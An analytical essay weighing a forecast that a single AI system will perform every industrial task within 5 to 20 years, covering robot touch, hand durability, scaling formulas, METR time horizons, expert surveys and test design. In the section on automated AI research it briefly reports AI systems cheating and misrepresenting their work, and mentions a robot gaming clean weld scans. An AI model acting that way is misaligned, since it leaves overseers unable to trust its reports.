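*CADBench* (2026), a separate benchmark from the same month, also found general models far from reliable at reconstructing design programs, especially for complicated shapes. Four months later, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't safely be compared with the top score for writing programs from pictures in the May BenchCAD paper, which was 0.318 out of 1, because OpenAI does not specify which tasks or scoring its figures cover. The comparison between Astra and Sol is safer, and it suggests that Astra makes far fewer mistakes.

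This supports the engineering part of the forecast, but it is weaker evidence about machining. A design program describes the finished shape, not how to clamp the metal, so Astra could draw Karvonen's brass part perfectly and still plan to drill through the clamp.

### Machines that work differently from people

A robot doesn't have to match every human ability, because machines often do a job differently than people do. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without scrubbing them. Manufacturers generally prefer robots built for a particular job over general-purpose humanoids, according to CUNY's *Silicon Valley Sees America's Factories as AI's Next Proving Ground* (2026).

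Special-purpose machines are compatible with the forecast as long as one trained model operates them. But an industrial task includes the engineering behind it, so if people have to design a new machine for each job, build its fixtures and adjust it until it works, they are still doing part of the task. To count as one general system, the model would have to recognise when a job needs a special machine, design it, and get it running. How much a special machine helps depends on what makes the job hard.

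### Touch and force

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks makes the best-known case that robots trained on video will lack an essential sense, touch. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip.

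His deeper argument is that engineers don't yet know what touch data a robot should record. Neural networks learned speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to record, compress and replay them for people, using techniques that preserved what mattered in the signal. No similar tradition exists for touch.

Holson gives the main counterexample to the claim that manipulation tasks need force sensing in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He had assumed that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require it, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. A wrist camera can see the robot's rubber fingers deform, and a network can learn to judge the force from that.

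Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) at the Toyota Research Institute tested both ideas on the same robot in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without touch pads on the fingers, and with and without a wrist camera. Other cameras stayed on throughout. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts each.

| Task | No wrist camera or touch | Touch only | Wrist camera only | Both |
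|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| Taking a marker pen out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 47% | 65% |

Holson is right that a wrist camera supplies some of the missing information, and Brooks is right that touch supplies more, at least for the bag and the whiteboard. For the plug, the difference between touch alone and the wrist camera alone could be due to chance, and even with both, the robot failed half the time. Touch made no difference to placing a rigid block, which was clearly visible to the cameras. The study used one kind of robot, one kind of sensor and a small policy, so a larger model might do better.

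Researchers have also begun to collect the missing data. In *TouchScale* (2026), additional training on 500 hours of human vision and touch recordings raised a robot's average success rate on four contact-rich tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%. That is a small dataset compared with the hundreds of thousands of hours used to train some other robot models. But *SimpleTouch* (2026) suggests that some robots don't need a large touch dataset. Its policy averaged 71% on four real tasks without touch pretraining, compared with 63% for a policy with it.

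A robot may need touch only while it is learning. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes training a student policy that has only cameras to imitate the actions and internal representations of a teacher policy that also has touch sensors. In simulation, the student succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the teacher and 61.5% for a camera-only policy trained without a teacher. On real robots, the same method raised the success rate from 50% to 72.5%. The camera images evidently contained signs of contact that the policy trained without a teacher had not learned to use. The method can't work when the images contain no such signs, as with a latch that looks the same whether or not it has engaged.

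A special tool can sense that latch engaging better than a fingertip can. A factory press, for example, can plot force against distance, and the latch shows up as a peak followed by a sudden drop. A general model that reads the curve and decides whether to push again would still count as one AI system. The tool helps much less when someone is feeling for a loose wire behind a panel, because nobody knows in advance which force to measure or where.

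### Hands that last

Sensors also need a hand that can withstand factory work, and Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough. The standard tool is still a gripper with two parallel jaws, and the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties.

Wear matters because factory robots repeat the same motions so often. A robot that grips a part once a minute for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, closes its fingers 288,000 times a year. If a finger cable lasted 100,000 grips (an illustrative figure), someone would have to replace it about every four months. Replacing parts can also disrupt the robot's policy, since Yang and colleagues found that the readings of their cheap touch pads varied after they fitted new ones.

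The rest of the robot's body has limits too. Understanding AI reports that a Unitree G1 humanoid can work for 5 to 15 minutes before its motors need about 10 minutes to cool, so it works about 33% to 60% of the time. Better motors should fix that, and larger industrial arms already run for whole shifts. Genesis has built a robot hand with human proportions and a matching glove that records touch, but its announcement gives no figures for wear.

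The counterargument based on special-purpose machines is strong here. A robot arm can switch between a suction cup for a box, a pair of jaws for a bolt and a spanner for a nut, and factories already use automatic tool changers. One model could control all these tools if its skill transfers from one to the next. It would still need a suitable tool for each awkward job, and the robot "Olympics" showed that a few millimetres of gripper width can rule a job out.

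### Know-how that nobody recorded

Karvonen thinks the models failed at machining mainly for lack of data. Programmers leave behind code and a history of every change, but a machined part doesn't show why the machinist chose one clamp over another or what they heard when the tool began to vibrate. Writing all of those details down would take longer than teaching an apprentice. Video would also miss some of them, such as a step of a thousandth of an inch that a finger can feel.

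Companies can record some of this knowledge if they pay for it. Genesis wants workers to wear its gloves during their normal jobs, which should capture how hard they press and perhaps how they test a surface with a fingertip. The recordings wouldn't include the reasons for those movements unless the workers also explained them.

A robot could instead rediscover the know-how by trial and error. Software can simulate most operations on a computer-controlled mill, and a simulation would probably expose the impossible clamping plan. Many other processes have no good simulator, and learning on real machines is expensive. Karvonen says that he caused thousands of dollars of damage in his early years in manufacturing, and that a single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands.

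A purpose-built machine can sometimes make the know-how unnecessary. If it measures the part after each light cut and adjusts the next one, it can compensate for bending without the trick with the thick bar. That still counts as one general system if the model sets up the measurements and corrections itself. This approach works best for long production runs, where a few ruined parts hardly matter, and less well in a repair shop, where the part may be the customer's only casting.

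### Rare faults

Experience is also scarce for problems that rarely occur. A few humanoid robots made by Agility Robotics worked normally for a long time, then began to fall over when they crouched. The company's chief technology officer told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the faulty leg had been flexing over time, and crouching eventually disconnected a cable. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in and the leg worked again, so a technician who examined the robot standing up would have found nothing wrong.

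Diagnosing rare faults is one area where a single system could have an advantage over people. Suppose a certain fault causes one breakdown in 5,000. In a factory with 200 machines that each break down four times a year, it would occur about once every six years. A model that learned from 100,000 such machines would get 80 examples a year, far more than any technician would see. But competing companies would have to share their repair records, and the records would have to give the true cause. An entry such as "replaced motor, working again" may teach the model the wrong cause.

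A manufacturer can avoid some diagnosis by replacing a whole module instead of finding the bad part inside it. One model could make the replacement, so this fits the forecast. But the fault may be in the wiring between modules, which a new module won't fix, and the new module will fail too if a missing clamp or a leaking pipe caused the first failure.

### A milling machine that stops without warning

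Repairing a faulty machine tool involves all these difficulties. Suppose a ten-year-old milling machine stops about three times a week with an alarm indicating that its table is not where the controller sent it. The cause could be a damaged cable to the position sensor, a worn drive screw, a loose coupling or a failing motor controller.

The technician starts with the alarm history and the manual, then chooses a test that separates the possible causes. One quick test is to flex the sensor cable while the machine holds its position. Suppose the cable is to blame with a probability of 30%. If flexing a bad cable sets off the alarm 60% of the time, and the alarm appears by coincidence 5% of the time otherwise, then an alarm during the test raises the probability to

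(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 84%.

If nothing happens, the probability that the cable is at fault falls only to about 15%, so the cable could still be the cause. A gauge against the table can then show whether the table returns to the same place after moving back and forth, which tests the screw and the coupling.

A general model could plausibly do much of this reasoning already, since it resembles debugging software. The risk, as Karvonen found, is that the model confidently proposes a plan with a physically impossible step. A technician who notices that a cover blocks the gauge will change the plan on the spot.

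The repair itself is further out of reach. The technician locks off the power, waits for stored charge to drain, and removes covers coated in coolant and metal chips. One screw has a rounded head and needs a different tool. The technician then threads the new cable through a flexible track and around a bracket, mostly by feel. The old cable may have worn through because a clamp was missing. Epoch rated robots' laboratory performance on a cleaner version of this work, connecting cables inside a new PC, as significantly limited at best. The repair can also take several hours, while Physical Intelligence's model had a memory of only 15 minutes.

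Confirming the repair takes time, as it does with any intermittent fault. If alarms occur at random, three times a week on average, there is a 5% chance of a full week without an alarm even if the repair did nothing.

A person guided by a model through an earpiece would still do the physical work. Machine builders could make it easier for the model to do the repair alone by using covers that release with one pull, cables that plug in from outside and sensors that test themselves. The repair would then be much closer to the plug insertion that robots are already learning. But factories often keep machine tools for decades, so a system that can do every industrial task would also have to repair machines designed for human mechanics.

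## Estimating the date

The forecast comes true only when one model can do the hardest industrial jobs as well as the easy ones. To put a date on that, a forecaster needs to know how far the model's failure rate must fall and how fast it is falling. One approach is to assume that failures, like the prediction errors of language models, fall as a power of the amount of training data:

f(D) = f₀ (D/D₀)^−α

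Here f₀ is the failure rate with today's data, D₀, and the exponent α measures how much extra data helps. If the data grow by a factor *g* every year, the failure rate reaches a target *f* after

t = ln(f₀/f) / (α ln g) years.

Suppose a robot fails in 10% of its attempts, but its production line can tolerate a failure rate of only 0.1%. The table shows how long the robot would need to reach that rate under various illustrative assumptions.

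| Effect of ten times more data on failures | Data needed | Time if data double each year | Time if data triple | Time if data grow fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts them tenfold (α = 1) | 100 times today's | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Cuts them threefold (α ≈ 0.48) | 16,000 times | 13.9 years | 8.8 years | 6.0 years |
| Halves them (α ≈ 0.30) | 4.4 million times | 22.1 years | 13.9 years | 9.5 years |

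If data triple every year, changing α alone moves the estimated date from early 2031 to late 2040. A stricter target of one failure in 10,000 would make all the times in the table 50% longer.

### What the scaling curves leave open

The scaling studies by Generalist and NVIDIA don't provide the α this calculation needs, because they measure errors in predicting the robot's next action rather than how often tasks fail. Reducing prediction errors can prevent many failures or none. If a plug jams whenever it arrives more than 2 millimetres off-centre, and the robot's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 millimetres, about 10% of attempts jam. Halving the standard deviation to 0.6 millimetres reduces that to about 0.1%, roughly a hundredfold drop. But if attempts fail because the camera can't see a bent pin, halving the error might not prevent any failures.

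Failures of the second kind, which more of the same data can't fix, limit how far the failure rate can fall. If they occur in 0.2% of attempts, then whatever α is, the robot can't reach a 0.1% failure rate without a new sensor or a different tool.

An average failure rate can also be misleading. If a model never fails at 99% of industrial tasks but fails one time in ten at the other 1%, its average is 0.1%, which meets the target, but the forecast would still be false.

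Generalist's results suggest that more data explains only part of the fall in failure rates. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the company's training data roughly doubled, while the average failure rate on tasks it selected fell from 36% to 1%. Even with α = 1, doubling the data would have cut the failure rate only to about 18%. Most of the gain probably came from changes to the model and its training, which the formula leaves out.

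The growth rate is just as uncertain. In late 2025, Generalist had collected 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 a week, which would almost triple its collection in a year. At the same weekly pace, the collection would grow by only about two thirds the following year, so to triple it every year, Generalist would have to keep increasing the number of hours it adds each week.

A hundred times Generalist's 270,000 hours is 27 million hours, which the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots could record in about seven months. Multiplying by 4.4 million instead gives 1.2 trillion hours, which would take all five million of the world's industrial robots 54 years to record if each worked half the time. If α is as low as 0.30, that much data might never exist, and progress would have to come from better methods.

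### Time horizons

Many headline dates come from a different trend, the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, where Ajeya Cotra works, defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending the trend suggests that by about 2030, AI systems could do tasks that take a person a month or more.

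Most of the tasks behind that trend involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every 8-hour job. It compares the model to a new hire or remote contractor who lacks an experienced employee's background knowledge.

A 50% success rate is also far below what a factory needs. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a factor of e^β each time the task length doubles, with β averaging about 0.6 on its main tasks. For a model with an 8-hour horizon, that curve implies the following:

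| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds |

The first two rows agree with METR's finding that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The last two rows extend the curve well beyond most of the evidence. A simpler model, with a constant risk of failure throughout a task, would give 42 seconds in the last row. Under either model, a system can have a long horizon on METR's charts and still be unreliable at a one-minute factory job.

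METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses nine existing benchmarks and some driving data to check whether other abilities follow the same trend. On mathematics contests, science questions and programming, models' horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast.

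Driving improved the slowest. METR used Tesla owners' reports of how far the driver-assistance software drove before the driver had to take over, a distance that doubled about every 20 months. A hundredfold improvement, the same as cutting failures from 10% to 0.1%, takes 6.6 doublings. That is about 11 years at Tesla's pace and just over two years at a doubling time of four months. Waymo's takeovers fell ninefold between 2015 and 2018, a pace that would imply about six years. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to compare them.

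The comparison includes robotics only through RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks. METR had to assume that each task would take a person as long as its recorded demonstration. It still wants task-by-task results to check whether longer tasks are harder for the models. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it had few domains with short horizons and doesn't know whether these will catch up or stagnate. It says the date of full automation depends on how quickly AI improves at the last skills to be automated, which for industry are probably physical.

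The slope β also matters here. On some benchmarks, such as questions about videos, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, so a time horizon meant little. Physical work may be similar. Seating a plug takes a person two seconds and sweeping a floor can take an hour, but seating the plug is harder for a robot. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* similarly notes that time horizons for office work can differ by many orders of magnitude from one task to another.

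### What the surveys ask

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could meet it without being able to do physical work such as welding.

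The institute also asks panellists to predict what the panel will later say. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. A comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* welcomes a correction on this point.

Other forecasts concern office work or the respondents' own jobs. According to Jauns.lv's *2027. gads varētu kļūt par pagrieziena punktu darba tirgū*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a chance of up to 65% that AI would be able to automate most office tasks before 2028. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers expected the same of theirs.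 Part of that gap may arise because a smaller share of Anthropic's employees do physical work.

The largest survey series that does cover physical work comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which the project conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It asked about two milestones:

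- **High-level machine intelligence:** AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour:** for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The table gives the years by which researchers, taken together, thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being possible. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest figures.

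| Round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest round, the two columns are 56 years apart. They should be close together, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why they differ so much, though the wording probably contributes. Someone asked about "every task" may think of benchmarks, while someone asked about occupations may picture a nurse or an electrician.

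The answer for the industrial forecast depends on which column is used, since 2042 falls within its window and 2098 is half a century too late. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that the project's headline date is biased because it leaves out the occupation answers. Both milestones are also stricter than the forecast in requiring machines to be cheaper than people, but looser in not requiring a single model.

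Even one column depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance by 2032, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

The sample may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. But AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers are also nearly two years old and predate every robot result from 2025 and 2026.

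The expected date looks more stable over a longer period. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. They defined this as AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person. More than a decade after that survey, researchers put a harder milestone at a similar date, so they have become more optimistic, though how much depends on how one compares the definitions.

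### Dates from people who build robots, and from sceptics

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence accepted five years, or about 2030, as a reasonable median for when a robot could run a house as well as a human housekeeper. The robot he had in mind would follow standing instructions, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, for six months or a year. He thinks researchers already have most of the pieces and need to combine them properly, though he says this can be as hard as inventing something new. He expects robots to progress as coding assistants did, taking on larger jobs as they become more capable.

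Patel inferred that such a robot could do most blue-collar work. Levine didn't endorse that, saying he didn't know enough about the full range of physical labour to estimate what share robots could do. He also expected people and robots working together to do better than either alone. His five-year estimate should therefore not count as a forecast for all of industry. He hoped that a robot would be doing useful work for customers within one or two years. The factory deployments of 2026 roughly match that, although most cover a single job.

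Gao Yang, chief scientist of the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, expects robots to meet a lower standard sooner. In AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), he predicts a "GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027, when a robot given a spoken instruction will attempt the task with a reasonable series of actions. The article opens with the much stronger claim that robots will complete most general-purpose tasks by then. GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt almost any writing task but often got it wrong. If robots reached Gao's milestone in mid-2027 and then took as long as language models did to get from GPT-3 to Astra, they would reach a comparable level in late 2033.

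Gao expects the first opportunity for industrial use within one to two years, followed by simple jobs in shops and other services. He thinks homes will be much harder than either. He cites fast progress and varied data from about 1,000 contractors who wear recording equipment at home or in factories. Spirit AI already has tens of robots on production lines at CATL and the retailer JD.com, but its robots succeed in only 90% of simple tasks in orderly living rooms. Gao says unscrewing a bottle cap and doing unfamiliar tasks are still difficult, and the forecast depends on both abilities.

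Rodney Brooks expects deployable robots to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. He cites the lack of good touch data and durable fingers. If he is right, AI will not perform tasks that need human-level dexterity in the early years of the forecast's window, but his prediction does not rule out the last ten years.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, are known for predicting late dates. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), one of them expects that around 2045 AI will be able to do everything a remote worker can, and the other expects this about five years earlier. Neither date covers physical work.

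Their argument starts from computing power. Over roughly a decade, developers increased the computing used to train the largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AI gained about one major new ability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude. It learned complex games first, then language, then reasoning. They think AI still lacks several more abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects, but they expect only three or four more orders of magnitude before computing takes up a sizeable share of the world economy. At the earlier rate, that would bring little more than one new ability, so the rest would have to come more slowly.

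The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a major ability, and it dates from April 2025, well before Astra. It also doesn't set a minimum date for industry. A model could master factory engineering before it could do every remote job, since factory engineering doesn't require writing novels or managing a hedge fund.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus is closer to the "one system" part of the forecast. Forecasters predict when a single AI system will pass a long conversation test, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. In late July 2026, their median forecast was October 2032. The assembly condition means the question covers physical skill as well as language, but assembling one model car is a tiny sample of industrial work.

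| Forecast | Date | Covers physical work? | Requires one system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao: attempts most spoken instructions | Mid-2027 | Yes, but attempts are enough | Not stated |
| Levine: runs a house | About 2030 | Household work | Not stated |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | October 2032 | One assembly job | Yes |
| Cotra: AI runs its own mines, power plants and chip factories | More likely than not within 10 years | Yes, as much as such an economy needs | No |
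| AI Impacts: every task | 2042 | Yes | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: all remote work | 2040 to 2045 | No | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | 2047 to 2050 | Mostly no | Not stated |
| AI Impacts: every occupation | 2098 | Yes | No |

None of these forecasts is about one model doing every industrial task, so averaging their dates would make little sense, even though five of the eight fall at least partly within the 5-to-20-year window.

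### Forecasts that missed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His forecast was broader than the present one and had the same time limit, and by 1985 it had failed. In a smaller, more recent case, Paul Christiano was too optimistic about driverless ride-hailing and lost bets on it.

Other forecasters have been too cautious. In 1997, after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer before a computer could beat people at Go. It took 19 years. Robots could also do most of the chores on Benjie Holson's list sooner than he expected.

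People remember these four forecasts because they were very wrong, so they show that forecasts can be too early or too late, but not how often each happens. The forecasts that were too early were about work in an open, changing world, while those that were too late were about a board game and a published list of chores, which developers could practise for. This pattern fits the evidence from factories, but four cases are too few to establish a rule.

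Games also show that progress at one task is a poor predictor of when computers will master another that looks similar. METR notes that computers surpassed the best chess players in 1997 but didn't surpass the best Go players until 2016 or the best poker players until 2017 to 2019.

### Would automated AI research shorten the wait?

The robot builders' dates all assume that people will do most of the research. If AI systems take over that research and build better successors, the resulting feedback loop, known as an intelligence explosion, could make progress much faster.

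By late 2026 AI systems were already doing a good deal of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its R&D that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year. It argues that the possibility of full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. It also notes that the systems sometimes cheat, misrepresent their work, or fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

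METR published the most direct evidence on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the researchers concluded the company's AI development was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate is also based on scores from well-specified tests, which are a poor guide to how well a robot would work inside a milling machine.

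Faster research could help robots in at least three ways. Better algorithms could learn more from each hour of data. AI programmers could build better simulators of materials such as cables and cloth. They could also write control software and design grippers, work for which human engineers are scarce.

Suppose data triple every year and better algorithms also double the value of each hour of data every year, so that effective data grow sixfold. Under the opening formula, the time to reach 0.1% failures then drops from 4.2 years to 2.6 if α is 1, and from 13.9 years to 8.5 if α is 0.30. Automated research would therefore save the most time in the pessimistic case, where extra data reduce failures the least.

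Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research won't be enough. Tom Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. His argument goes as follows:

1. AI systems become good at what they practise, not at everything at once.
2. For most work, companies have descriptions of the task but no record of anyone doing it.
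3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because researchers in a data centre can't tell whether a simulated success would count in the real world.
5. AI systems therefore have to go out and do the work, which takes time and money.

He considers code the main exception, because a program on the internet is the work itself, not a description of it. He guesses that building coding models would take tens of billions of hours of human labour if the internet had never existed, and says most other kinds of work are now where coding would be without the internet. For machining and repair, this closely matches Adam Karvonen's account of know-how that nobody wrote down.

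Reed uses a software benchmark to illustrate the problem of judging success. The programs' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An isolated AI researcher could keep raising its scores on such a benchmark without improving the product, much like the robot rewarded for clean weld scans.

His argument is strongest where success depends on what people want. He adds that customers reveal their preferences only when they choose in a market, so even a perfect simulator couldn't generate that information beforehand. Much industrial work has a more definite goal, and the behavior of metals doesn't depend on who buys them. Robots using policies trained in simulation have already inserted real pegs and connectors, so the fourth step of his argument is too sweeping for assembly with rigid parts.

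Evidence from Astra, which appeared after Reed's essay, is mixed. Its success with the block and bowl suggests that general ability can carry over to a new body with little practice in the new domain, but its failures with the puzzle piece are what Reed's first step would predict.

Even if an AI system needs separate practice for every skill, learning them all may not take long. Reed cites Mechanize, which says one of its engineers spends a week building a training environment to correct one observed weakness in a model. At that rate, building one environment for each of O*NET's roughly 6,000 industrial tasks would take about 125 engineer-years, a modest project for a large AI company. Automated engineers could do it faster. But many tasks would need more than one environment, and for physical tasks someone would also have to supply robots and things for them to work on, such as worn pumps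 and half-built houses.

Reed also considers whether automated researchers might invent a method that lets AI learn a new job almost immediately once it is deployed outside the data centre. He doubts that they could choose between such methods without varied real problems to test them on. Robotics companies can partly meet this need by testing learning methods on laboratory robots with unfamiliar tools and parts. These tests would be enough to choose a method for learning workbench tasks quickly, but perhaps not one for learning to run a chemical plant.

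Even if AI sped up research, some waiting would remain. If research takes seven of the 14 years in the pessimistic case, and building robots, collecting data and watching for failures take the other seven, then making research ten times faster cuts the total to 7.7 years. Even instant research would leave seven. Accelerated tests, such as shaking a connector on a rig for a week, can shorten those remaining years, and AI could design more of them. Someone would still have to compare the results with connectors that had spent years on the road.

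## Tests that would settle the question

One system that performs all industrial tasks would prove the forecast right. Until the forecast window closes at the end of 2046, any other evidence, including failures, can only make the forecast more or less likely, and it quickly becomes outdated. For example, a robot jamming a plug in 2030 would be weak evidence about robots built 16 years later.

Robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index (reported by Ticong, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, April 2026). That figure matches the top result in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, where the winning team fully completed 12.4% of its attempts on the hidden test (BEHAVIOR Challenge, *Challenge Leaderboard*). The 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and allowed less time for each, yet He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report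 in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that they came second with 41.2%.

How much a result should shift the odds depends on how much more likely it is if the forecast is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. If a robot then passes a test that it would be twice as likely to pass were the forecast true, the odds become 2 to 3, or 40%. A company's video of a robot folding a towel should hardly change the odds, because companies would release such videos whether or not the forecast is true.

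### A decisive test

A test of the forecast could go as follows:

1. Evaluators draw 59 tasks at random from a public catalogue, such as the roughly 6,000 industrial statements in O*NET. People who do the work turn each statement into a specific job with a clear pass mark.
2. The evaluators choose several sites for each job, with machines and parts that the developer hasn't seen. The developer learns what the jobs are only when preparation starts.
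3. For each job, the developer gets 40 hours of practice and 100 demonstrations. Any fixture, light or barrier that people add to the site goes on the record as preparation.
4. The developer hands over one set of weights, and the evaluators use it for all 59 jobs. The model may keep notes and programs that it wrote for itself during practice.
5. Trained workers do the same jobs with the same parts, to set the standard.
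6. Evaluators with no stake in the result run the trials. They count successes, interventions, damage, time and cost.
7. They publish every attempt, including the failures, with video.

The test tasks have to be drawn at random and late because developers are good at practising for a known list, as Physical Intelligence showed with Benjie Holson's chores.

The allowance in step 3 is a judgement based on roughly an experienced worker's first week in a new job. If engineers had a year for each job, they could build a separate system every time, and the test would mostly measure their work. The test also counts site changes for this reason. Market Business News reports that BMW's trial of Figure's humanoids required extra safety barriers, partitions and better 5G coverage, none of which would appear in a success rate.

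Holding the developer to one set of weights would make the test much harder. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports the developers' own evaluation of three versions of their system on the 100 tasks of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge. A single model fully completed the task in 27.2% of attempts, several models together in 40.6%, and the complete system in 45.4%. The developers also used extra sets of weights, and their software switched between them according to the task and the skill it needed.

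Evaluators need to be independent because small choices in how a test is run can change the result. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) saw the measured success rate for the same model, task and props vary between 0% and 100%. They then had three kinds of people run the same tests: those who had recorded the training data, newcomers who had read only the instructions, and the model's developers. The developers got better results because they had noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept placing the object there, in positions that looked random.

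The layout of the equipment can distort a robot test even when the evaluator is honest. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) found that moving the camera and a bin from opposite sides of the robot to the same side changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two models he was comparing. He recommends running competing models in random order, on the same equipment and in the same session, without telling the operator which model is running.

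### How many trials

Suppose the standard for a job is a success rate above 99.9%. If the true rate were 99.9% or lower, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be at most 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

So 2,995 attempts without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the robot meets the standard for that job. The same reasoning gives the number of jobs. If the system could do no more than 95% of the catalogue, the chance that 59 randomly drawn jobs were all within its ability would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. The whole test therefore takes

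59 × 2,995 ≈ 177,000 trials,

or 2,945 machine-hours at one minute each. Ten robots working around the clock could finish in 12 days if nobody had to reset anything. Since a job that falls short of the standard can still pass by luck, the confidence in the combined result is slightly lower, at about 94%.

Robotics researchers usually run far fewer trials than these tests would need. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on robot models and found that most ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave a confidence interval. He calculates that measuring one model's success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 trials. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials if the researcher records only success or failure.

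But a rule that allows no failures is too strict. A robot that fails once in 10,000 attempts fails a tenth as often as the standard allows, yet it would almost certainly fail at least once in 177,000 trials. Evaluators can avoid rejecting such a robot by running more trials and allowing a few failures in each job. Every row of the table gives the same 95% confidence for a single job.

| Failures allowed per job | Trials per job | Trials for 59 jobs | Chance that a robot failing once in 10,000 attempts passes every job |
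|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 177,000 | Almost none |
| 3 | 7,750 | 457,000 | 62% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 620,000 | 96% |

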